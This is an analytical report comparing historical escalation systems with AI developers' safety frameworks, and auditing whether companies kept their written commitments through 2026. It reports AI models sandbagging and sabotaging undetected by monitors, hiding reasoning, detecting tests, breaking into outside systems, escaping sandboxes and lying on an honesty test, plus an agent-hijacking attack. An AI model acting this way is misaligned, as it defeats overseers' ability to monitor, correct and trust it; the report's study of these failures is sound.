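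The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice, which annulled their conclusions on 13 July 2004 (case C-27/04). It held that ministers could not suspend the procedure in a way the rules did not provide for, or change their earlier recommendations to the two countries without a new proposal from the Commission. But the court refused to consider the complaint that ministers had failed to adopt the next step, because a failed vote produces no decision that a court can annul.

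The Commission therefore won its case but did not get what it wanted, because ministers could no longer invent a way out of the procedure yet could still decline to take its next step. Neither country paid a fine. In 2005 the governments amended the pact to allow longer deadlines and more excuses, and by the middle of 2007 both deficits had fallen and ministers had closed the two cases. Some economists thought the original rules too rigid for a weak economy, and the amended version may have been better policy. But the original commitment had not held the first time it threatened large members.

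### The colour-coded terrorism alert

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush created the Homeland Security Advisory System, which had five risk levels rising from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red. Federal agencies had to take protective measures suited to each level. Officials used their judgement to choose the level, based on intelligence that the public couldn't see.

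US officials started the color-coded terrorism alert system at yellow and never used the two lower levels, green and blue. They raised the national level to orange several times. They used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there broke up a plot to blow up airliners. Air travel then stayed at orange for more than four years.

This might mean that the danger never fell. It is hard to tell, because nobody had published criteria for the blue level, and an official who lowered the level shortly before an attack would have had to defend that decision. But a warning that lasts for years stops being informative. In April 2011 the government replaced the colours with alerts about particular threats, each of which expires on a set date unless officials extend it.

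### Comparing the cases

| System | Trigger | Who bore the cost of a step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock-market halts | Automatic | All traders, for 15 minutes | Exchanges halted on time on four days in March 2020 and kept the rules |
| China's stock-market halts | Automatic | All traders, for up to a day | Exchanges halted as planned on two days; the regulator then suspended the system |
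| US bank rules | Automatic for capital, discretionary for everything else | The bank's owners and managers | Regulators mostly took the required steps, too late to prevent losses; Silicon Valley Bank failed before reaching one |
| New Zealand's alert levels | Discretionary | Almost everyone in the country | Top level within four days; slow exit in 2021 |
| England's tiers | Discretionary | Residents and businesses in each area | Top tier too weak; ministers added another and then locked down the country |
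| EU deficit rules | Vote by finance ministers | The governments in breach, and their voters | Ministers stopped the procedure; a court annulled their decision; governments loosened the rules |
| US terrorism alert | Discretionary | Public agencies, police and travellers | Never reached the two lowest levels; replaced after nine years |

The cases in the table are too few and too mixed to show that automatic triggers hold and discretionary ones do not. The American halts were automatic, but they were also short, well rehearsed and the same for every trader, and any of these might explain why the exchanges carried them out. New Zealand's ministers used pure discretion and took the costliest step in the table within days. The cases also differ in how success was judged. Exchanges succeeded by stopping trading on time, whereas the auditors judged the bank rules by how much money the insurance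 fund lost.

The share of failures among these five systems also can't be used to estimate how often such systems fail in general. The five are famous because something dramatic happened to them and somebody wrote an official report about it. A ladder that worked quietly for 20 years would be less likely to appear in such a list, and so would one that officials ignored from the start.

A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. Silicon Valley Bank shows that compulsory steps don't guarantee any warning, and China's halts show that officials can follow a plan exactly and still regret it. The events of November 2003 show that putting a procedure into European law doesn't ensure that governments will carry it out. New Zealand shows that a government can choose an expensive step before the harm is visible.

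#### Where AI differs

Traders can all see the S&P 500 and agree on its value, but AI developers have no comparable measure of danger, as Anthropic's trouble in defining automated research shows. AI measurements are closer to bank capital, which takes expert judgement to calculate and can look healthy for months after trouble has started. Mehta's proposed buffers for AI models would have some of the same weakness.

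A market halt also treats competitors alike and ends in minutes. An AI company that stops training may wait for months while its rivals carry on, so it has much more reason to dispute that the trigger has been met. Most frontier safety frameworks leave that decision to the company's management. Banks, by contrast, answer to an outside regulator, and even in the EU the country in breach had no vote on its own case.

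The magnet effect could have an equivalent in AI. A company that expects its next test to trigger a hold on a model might release it early or rush the work that the hold would forbid. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the company would have the same reason as a trader to act early, because the chance of a hold rises as test scores approach a published threshold.

Exchanges could survive their mistakes and learn from them. Traders who lost money in 1997 could trade again the next morning, and the deposit insurance fund repaid the customers of failed banks. But if an AI developer sets its trigger for protection against theft too high, a model's weights may be stolen, and it can never get them back. It may therefore have only one chance to set the trigger correctly.

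AI restrictions should be easier to carry out in one respect, because a company can stop a model it hosts by switching off access on its own computers, whereas New Zealand needed five million people to stay at home. OpenAI's rule that work stops automatically when a model in training reaches the internet is much like a circuit breaker. A halt to a whole development programme is more like the European procedure, because it may last for months and the people who have to order it will also bear the losses.

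## Have AI developers taken the steps they wrote down?

Anthropic first had to tighten its protections under its own policy on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its earlier models had been at level 2 of its AI Safety Levels. Evaluators found that Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons, so Anthropic released it under level 3, with stronger protection against misuse and theft. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID.

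Anthropic did what its policy required and had the protections ready the day it released Opus 4. Outsiders could not tell whether preparing them had delayed the release. No one outside the company had the authority to check its rating of the model, because such policies were still entirely voluntary in the United States.

In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. By May 2025 it had published broad capability thresholds for level 4, but not the detailed "warning sign" tests it had promised with them. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic therefore broke no rule that still applied. But it also announced that Opus 4 did not need level 4 protections, and without the tests outsiders had little to check that claim against.

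OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company treated it as High capability in biology without being certain it had reached that level, so OpenAI's framework required security controls and safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI had outlined its preparations for models near this threshold in June, so it had started work before it had a product ready to release.

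Outsiders had more chance to check ChatGPT agent than to check Opus 4. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT agent and kept running test attacks on it after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. Its testers first thought an attacker couldn't use them, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites.

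These flaws show that skilled outsiders can find serious problems that a developer has missed. But OpenAI had invited the testers, and they could not have stopped the release. The flaws were unrelated to biological weapons, although government experts also helped OpenAI test its safeguards against biological misuse.

### Releases that strained the rules

The next High rating led to a dispute. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Its framework requires safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse for that rating. OpenAI said in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI conceded on page 29 of the same report that the measures might not appear to meet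 the required standard.

OpenAI said in its defence that its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, did not find the framework ambiguous.

The text mostly supports OpenAI's critics. OpenAI's table of requirements calls for misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity capability, and it attaches no condition about autonomy. The next column, which describes the danger, does mention autonomy. It warns that a model with both abilities might get past the company's monitoring and so undermine its defences against every other risk. OpenAI has some basis for its reading, but it treats part of the explanation as a condition of the rule.

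The reading is also hard to reconcile with the precautionary rating. OpenAI rated the model High for hacking because it wasn't sure the model was below that level. OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy either, yet it treated the model as lacking that capability. California's SB 53 had already made it illegal for a large developer to break its published framework, but no independent body could settle what the framework meant before the model went on sale.

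Google also had a dispute that month. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

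That looks like a material increase. When the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. Google later said that it had also run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had run on this newer model from the start. If so, people used a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the old one. Google may have done the required tests without publishing them, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

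#### xAI's honesty threshold

The xAI case is easier to judge because its rule set a numerical threshold. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, xAI published a full framework. The framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will state things it doesn't believe. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test.

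xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding, but it did not dispute the score. As Gallagher describes the rule, it has no exception for coding models, and she points out that losing control may be more of a danger with a model that acts on a computer than with one that only talks. A coding agent that falsely reports that its tests have passed can cause damage its user won't notice. By her account, xAI missed a step it had published a week earlier.

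xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, just inside the limit at 49 percent. (Gallagher labels this figure an honesty rate, but it can only be a rate of lying if the model was just below the threshold.) A margin of one point means little. If the test had 1,000 independent questions, chance would typically move the score by about 1.6 points in either direction, so a model that scored 49 percent would have roughly one chance in four of really lying more than half the time.

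### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply its Critical level for the first time in August 2026. On 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its Astra model. It announced this the next day and voluntarily told the White House. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

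| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that many Astra workloads were still on hold, as was its largest planned training run |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
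| 3 September | Released Astra with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted |

The written requirements were more complicated than the announcement of a slowdown suggested, and OpenAI met some of them better than others.

#### Safeguards during development

The framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached the Critical level or that OpenAI expects to reach it. In response, OpenAI immediately moved tests into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and monitored every use of the model as an agent. Work that didn't meet the new controls stopped, and safety research moved to the new environments first.

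OpenAI said that if the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covered, a significant addition for a company short of chips.

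#### The halt

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, although its framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified the necessary safeguards. Some training and testing continued throughout August under the new controls.

Whether this broke the framework depends on when Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI can argue that this happened on 1 September, when it rated Astra Critical and set out the safeguards, so the halt ended as soon as it began. On a stricter reading, the rule concerns what the model can do, and Astra may already have had the ability on 7 August. Even that reading might require only a short halt, because OpenAI had defined stricter security requirements for Astra in the meantime.

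OpenAI was less cautious with Astra than with its earlier High ratings. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, it took the required step because it couldn't rule out that the models had reached the threshold. If OpenAI had treated Astra the same way, it would have halted all development on 7 August. The framework doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to apply the same standard to both ratings, but the company became less cautious just when the required step became more disruptive. It also restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it confirmed that Astra itself was Critical.

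#### The promised update

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023. The company was still rewriting it on 18 August. In posts on 1 and 3 September, OpenAI measured Astra against the existing thresholds and cited no revised framework.

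OpenAI had stated an expectation without committing to a deadline, but the update was the obvious place to include the missing list of Critical safeguards.

#### Safeguards for release

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued in 2025 that this phrase would fit any level of danger and so sets no particular standard. OpenAI did at least publish evidence that outsiders can discuss.

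On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This cut the share of successful requests by about four-fifths, but refusals alone would not be enough. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also used separate filters, stricter refusals for suspicious accounts, and monitoring that can stop a task. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses even to write code demonstrating an attack, and only a group of testers initially had access to the model for advanced security work.

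OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It set traps based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

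The evidence on monitoring was worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than its predecessor over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

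If a model rated High or Critical has this kind of ability to undermine its safeguards, one response the framework lists is to require a case for the safeguards that holds up despite it. OpenAI argued that the evasion occurred largely when testers asked for it, that the model normally complies with restrictions better than its predecessor, and that alignment is the main defence, with monitoring only a second layer. This argument is reasonable if the alignment tests are sound. But Rodriguez reported that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, which makes its perfect record on the traps less reassuring.

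As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI followed the release procedure, but it also judged the result. It had promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing, but the framework gives no outside tester a veto. The process took 27 days from the first public warning to release.

### Pauses after incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped more work than its concern about Astra's abilities can explain. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it immediately suspended research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the other work case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the training stage that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it planned to release.

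The framework did not require a pause. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, the framework requires it only to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. That review could lead to a pause. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. The pause was therefore improvised, though it is hard to separate the response to the break-in from the response to the concern about Astra. OpenAI's August post gave both as reasons for slowing down, while its September post linked the two-week pause to the break-in.

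Altman presented the slowdown as a kept promise, writing that OpenAI had always said it would "take action" if its models' abilities outstripped progress on safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Almost anything would count as taking action, so the promise gives little reason to expect a pause next time. Axios took his remark as a sign that Astra was showing misalignment, but two weeks later OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

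On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its risk report were followed. On 31 August, it disclosed that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured tests.

Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks and no restriction that an incident would trigger, so these measures were improvised too. Halting the tests removed an obvious danger but also reduced what outsiders could learn about the models when they had good reason to ask. A step written in advance could have specified who would continue the evaluations in a safer environment, and by when.

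#### The September pause

As part of its August repairs, OpenAI redesigned its networks so that a single compromised workload should not be able to reach the internet. But on 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

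During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted environments. They found unknown flaws in open-source software, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. They also found mistakes in how OpenAI had configured some services. Some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

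OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company's announcements did not disclose the restart for three weeks, and the public learned of it only on 23 October.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses that they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

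OpenAI later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but it did not estimate how large. No written step had required the pause. In November, the company adopted an automatic stop for models in training that would now cover a similar incident.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI may have been following its written framework, which forbids releasing a Critical model without sufficient safeguards and allows a model's tendency to follow instructions to count as evidence that they are sufficient. But the reported reason would also fit a decision by managers that the model wasn't good enough to sell.

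### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect its weights from theft and make its models behave more reliably. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei called the delay a precaution and said it was not a response to an incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred.

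Anthropic also held back some advanced models from general release that had not met the standards it considered necessary, and improved its tools for detecting misuse. It limited internal use of another model while staff tested it further. The same announcement included the 14-day waiting period.

None of this ended the company's research or took its products off the market. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

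The policy did not require the delay. It provides for one only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and conditions about competitors also hold. Anthropic had reported meeting the threshold that month, but its stated reasons for the delay concerned its own security and models. The extra security staff fit the policy's plan for that threshold, which includes ambitious security research, but the delay and the waiting period went beyond it.

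Critics object that outsiders cannot verify such a delay, because they would need to know when Anthropic had planned to start and whether lack of chips or unfinished research would have held it up anyway. A developer can also use the smaller projects to try out much of the next model's design before the main run begins, which makes it less clear what has been delayed. Gallagher had already identified the lack of independent verification as a gap in the laws that rely on companies' frameworks. OpenAI, as a competitor, has the same difficulty, and complained on the day of Anthropic's announcement that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies kept to comparable standards.

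Amodei wrote that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They could see whether the main training run had started and whether staff were using a new model during its waiting period. The public would benefit only if the evaluators were free to publish what they saw. They could also more easily confirm that a run had not begun than establish when it would have begun otherwise.

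### The count

The table lists the measures in each episode separately because a company can follow one rule and miss another at the same time. A measure counts as followed if the framework in force required it and the company took it, missed if the framework required it and the company did not take it, and improvised if the company restricted itself without a written requirement.

| Date | What the framework called for | What the company did | Who outside could check | Result |
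|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic: stronger protections against biological weapons | Applied them to Claude Opus 4 by release day | Nobody with authority | Followed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: define level 4 before reaching level 3 | Had already changed the promise | Anyone comparing versions | Rewritten |
| July 2025 | OpenAI: safeguards for High in biology | Applied them to ChatGPT agent before release | Government testers, by invitation | Followed |
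| August 2025 | xAI: no release of a model that lies more than half the time | Released Grok Code Fast 1 at 71.9% | Anyone with the score | Missed |
| February 2026 | OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for High in cybersecurity | Argued that the rule did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex | Anyone could compare the texts; nobody could rule on them | Missed, though OpenAI disputes it |
| February 2026 | Google: new evaluations after a large improvement | Cited old tests for Deep Think, then said it had done more | Nobody | Unclear |
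| August 2026 | OpenAI: extra safeguards while developing a model near Critical | Tightened controls on Astra from 7 August and paused work that fell short | Few, if any | Followed |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: halt at Critical until it specifies safeguards | Stopped part of the work on Astra; rated it Critical after 25 days | Few, if any | Unclear |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: framework update expected before any Critical model | Rated Astra under the existing framework | Anyone | Missed, though only an expectation |
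| September 2026 | OpenAI: sufficient safeguards before release | Released Astra with restrictions, 27 days after the first warning | Selected testers, without a veto | Followed |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI: a review of its safeguards | Paused some training for two weeks | Few, if any | Improvised |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic: nothing specific | Halted outside cyber evaluations | The evaluators | Improvised |
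| September 2026 | OpenAI: a review of its safeguards | Paused its most capable models for 11 days | METR and Redwood had seen the systems but not verified the repairs | Improvised |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: sufficient safeguards before release | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody | Unclear |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: no delay on these grounds | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Embedded evaluators, in part | Improvised |
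| November 2026 | Anthropic: nothing specific | Held some releases and limited one model internally | Embedded evaluators, in part | Improvised |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: nothing specific | Adopted a 14-day waiting period | Embedded evaluators, in part | Improvised |

Companies followed four written steps, missed three and improvised six restrictions. Three cases are unclear, and in one the company had rewritten the promise before it applied. These counts are not a compliance rate, because a model that passes its tests and goes on sale with the right safeguards rarely makes the news. The number of improvised restrictions also drops from six to four if Anthropic's November measures are counted as one decision.

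The four steps that companies followed mostly involved adding safeguards to a model, which they then released, within a month in Astra's case. OpenAI and Anthropic improvised the broader stops, which halted OpenAI's training in August and September and Anthropic's pretraining in November. The one written rule that called for a complete halt to development led to only a partial halt.

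## Why are steps skipped, delayed or rewritten?

A developer can sincerely promise to stop and later find that stopping would cost it more than continuing. In an example with invented figures, a model meets the trigger for halting training. Stopping would cost the developer $2 billion because rivals would take its lead. Continuing carries a 2 percent chance of $50 billion in harm, or an expected $1 billion. But the developer would pay for only a fifth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, so its own expected loss is $0.2 billion.

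Let $L$ be the cost of stopping, $p$ the chance of harm, $H$ the size of the harm and $s$ the developer's share of it. Let $B$ be what breaking the promise would cost the developer in fines, resignations and lost trust. The developer stops only if

$$B>L-s\,p\,H.$$

In billions of dollars, the right-hand side is $2-0.2\times0.02\times50=1.8$, so breaking the promise would have to cost the developer more than $1.8 billion. California's maximum fine for breaking a published framework is $1 million. If rivals stop too, and the cost of stopping falls to $0.3 billion, breaking the promise would have to cost only a little over $0.1 billion.

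| Situation | Breaking the promise must cost more than |
|---|---|
| Rivals go on | $1.8 billion |
| Rivals go on, and outsiders notice only half of all broken promises | $3.6 billion |
| Rivals go on, and the developer pays for all the harm | $1 billion |
| Rivals stop | $0.1 billion |
| Rivals stop, and the developer pays for all the harm | Nothing; it stops anyway |

The developer's estimate of the danger matters little here. Without any promise, it would stop at a 3 percent chance of harm if its rivals also stopped, but the chance would have to reach 20 percent if they continued.

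The model leaves out several things that would change the answer. A company can't pay more than it owns, so its share of the harm shrinks as the harm grows, and its incentive to stop falls furthest short for the worst disasters. But its leaders may refuse to risk lives for any amount of money, or its staff may refuse to continue. The model also assumes that stopping prevents the harm, although a rival may build the same AI system a few months later. And the developer has to estimate the 2 percent figure itself, knowing that a high estimate may cost it $2 billion.

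The developer can also rewrite the promise before the trigger is met. If rewriting costs $0.5 billion in embarrassment, the developer loses $0.7 billion in expectation by rewriting and continuing, compared with $2 billion by stopping. Raising the penalty for breaking a promise won't help, because a developer that rewrites the promise first doesn't break it.

### When the pressure is strongest

Rivals matter most when one is close enough to take the lead during a pause and would not pause itself. A developer two years ahead could pause for six months and lose little. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a unilateral pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing. Both wanted well-resourced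 companies in several countries, including China, to pause at the same time under verifiable terms, and neither promised to pause first.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 shows that a company near the front can halt alone for a short time without regulation. This contradicts the suggestion by the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

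Ambiguous evidence leads to inaction mainly when the next step is disruptive. Anthropic could not determine how dangerous its models were from quick biology tests or a long laboratory trial, but it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent. Both companies could add protections and still release their models. OpenAI was less cautious with Astra, where the next step was to halt development.

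Uncertainty is more dangerous when the people who interpret the evidence are also responsible for lost revenue and nobody can overrule them. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the internal group that advises on safeguards. It also said it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a SaferAI study that scored twelve companies, concluded that without more specific, binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether a company's practices are adequate.

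A plan can also fail, even if everybody wants to follow it, when people take longer to notice a danger, decide what to do and act than the danger takes to grow. Anthropic found that more powerful models were available by the time its biology studies finished. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew their money faster than any graduated step could have worked. Developers have the same trouble with safeguards they leave for later. Anthropic left the upper levels of its original policy largely undefined, expecting to fill them in as it learned more, and OpenAI specified its Critical safeguards only when it had a model that needed them.

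Users create pressure when a step would remove something they already rely on and have no substitute for. Withdrawing a released model may shut down customers' products, whereas holding back an unreleased one disappoints people who have never used it. The public evidence for this pressure is thin. The June 2026 suspension annoyed customers, but the government had ordered it. Karnofsky gives an inside view of a milder measure, filtering. Anthropic's staff had to handle complaints about blocked harmless requests and decide which customers to exempt. He also noticed pressure in the other direction, because colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain any weakening in the next update of a published report.

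Governments are likely to override a step when they want the model in use and can hurt a company that refuses. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, though it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. These were limits on use, not steps on a ladder, but a government could punish a company for a halt in the same way. Politicians can also override a step when it threatens them, as European finance ministers did in 2003.

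### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Several of these causes contributed to version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind.

GovAI explains that Anthropic's promise always had an exception. The 2023 version exempted an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the risk.

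Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were careless. It now starts with modest commitments and adds stronger ones if it has a clear lead or its rivals also have strong protections. Version 3.0 turned security capable of stopping theft by foreign states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also dropped Anthropic's promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

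Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that worked much better than its own and cost no more to adopt, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it has committed to comparing its safeguards with theirs and describing what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

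Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and upper-level requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had reported that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the upper levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

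#### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, had pushed for it since February 2025. He wrote that he had never seen a unilateral pause as a core goal of such policies. He had wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks, and he thought they could do all of this without an unbreakable promise.

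Karnofsky's most concrete argument concerned the next level of the old policy. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that would trigger it within two years. People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it without pausing, perhaps for years, or giving security so much priority that the effect would be similar. Staff lost the urgency they had felt about the previous level. They could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement did not apply soon.

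He also thought the old policy distorted the company's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the upper thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown, which could have been extremely damaging to the company and, he expected, of little benefit to the public. He described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to call the company's safeguards strong enough. He had felt this pressure himself, but he didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls.

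Karnofsky did not expect a company's pause to alarm others in a useful way. He described a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high. He thought a company that paused in this zone would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He considered a unilateral pause justified in some possible circumstances, and had a private document describing them, but he did not trust himself to turn them into a rule.

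He considered keeping the old pledge and later using its escape clause. That would have left staff with two incompatible plans, one describing what they could achieve and the other what would make the risk very low. He also feared that Anthropic would invoke the clause, nobody would react, and other companies would conclude that they could drop a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

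#### The critics and the replies

The most bitter complaint is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks how far Anthropic broke its promises, and notes that Karnofsky did not work there when the company made them. Under Karnofsky's post, the commenter who recalled employees telling him to hold Anthropic to the policy made a similar point with the example of a website that promises never to share private messages, then shares them after using a clause that lets it change its privacy policy. Nobody would say the website had kept its word, even though it had followed its own terms.

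Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee whom the commenter had quoted, replied that he had been responding to a claim that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. He said that it did, and that whether Anthropic might later change those conditions was a separate matter. He added that he had always said such policies would work mainly by turning into regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely. His reply fits the literal words of the earlier exchange. But other commenters pointed out that the question had been what Anthropic would "actually commit" to, and most people would take that to include whether the commitment would last.

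The commenter also said he had warned employees for years that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable, and that nearly all of them dismissed him. If he is right, Anthropic could have known in 2023 that it would not be able to keep this part of the promise.

GovAI's more practical worry was that, without the pledge, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that announces a pause strongly signals that it believes the danger is serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway would not get the same reaction. Other companies that had copied Anthropic's policy might also weaken theirs without adopting its new reports. GovAI thought Anthropic could at least have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing very capable models.

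Even so, GovAI's authors ended up cautiously in favour of the change. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Gallagher, who tracks broken commitments for the Midas Project, agreed with much of this diagnosis but was more critical. She argued that the old policy had failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, and that companies that write their own rules will converge on the weakest ones. She quoted Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who had predicted in July 2024 that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and suppliers who pay for training would not accept a promise that reduced their returns.

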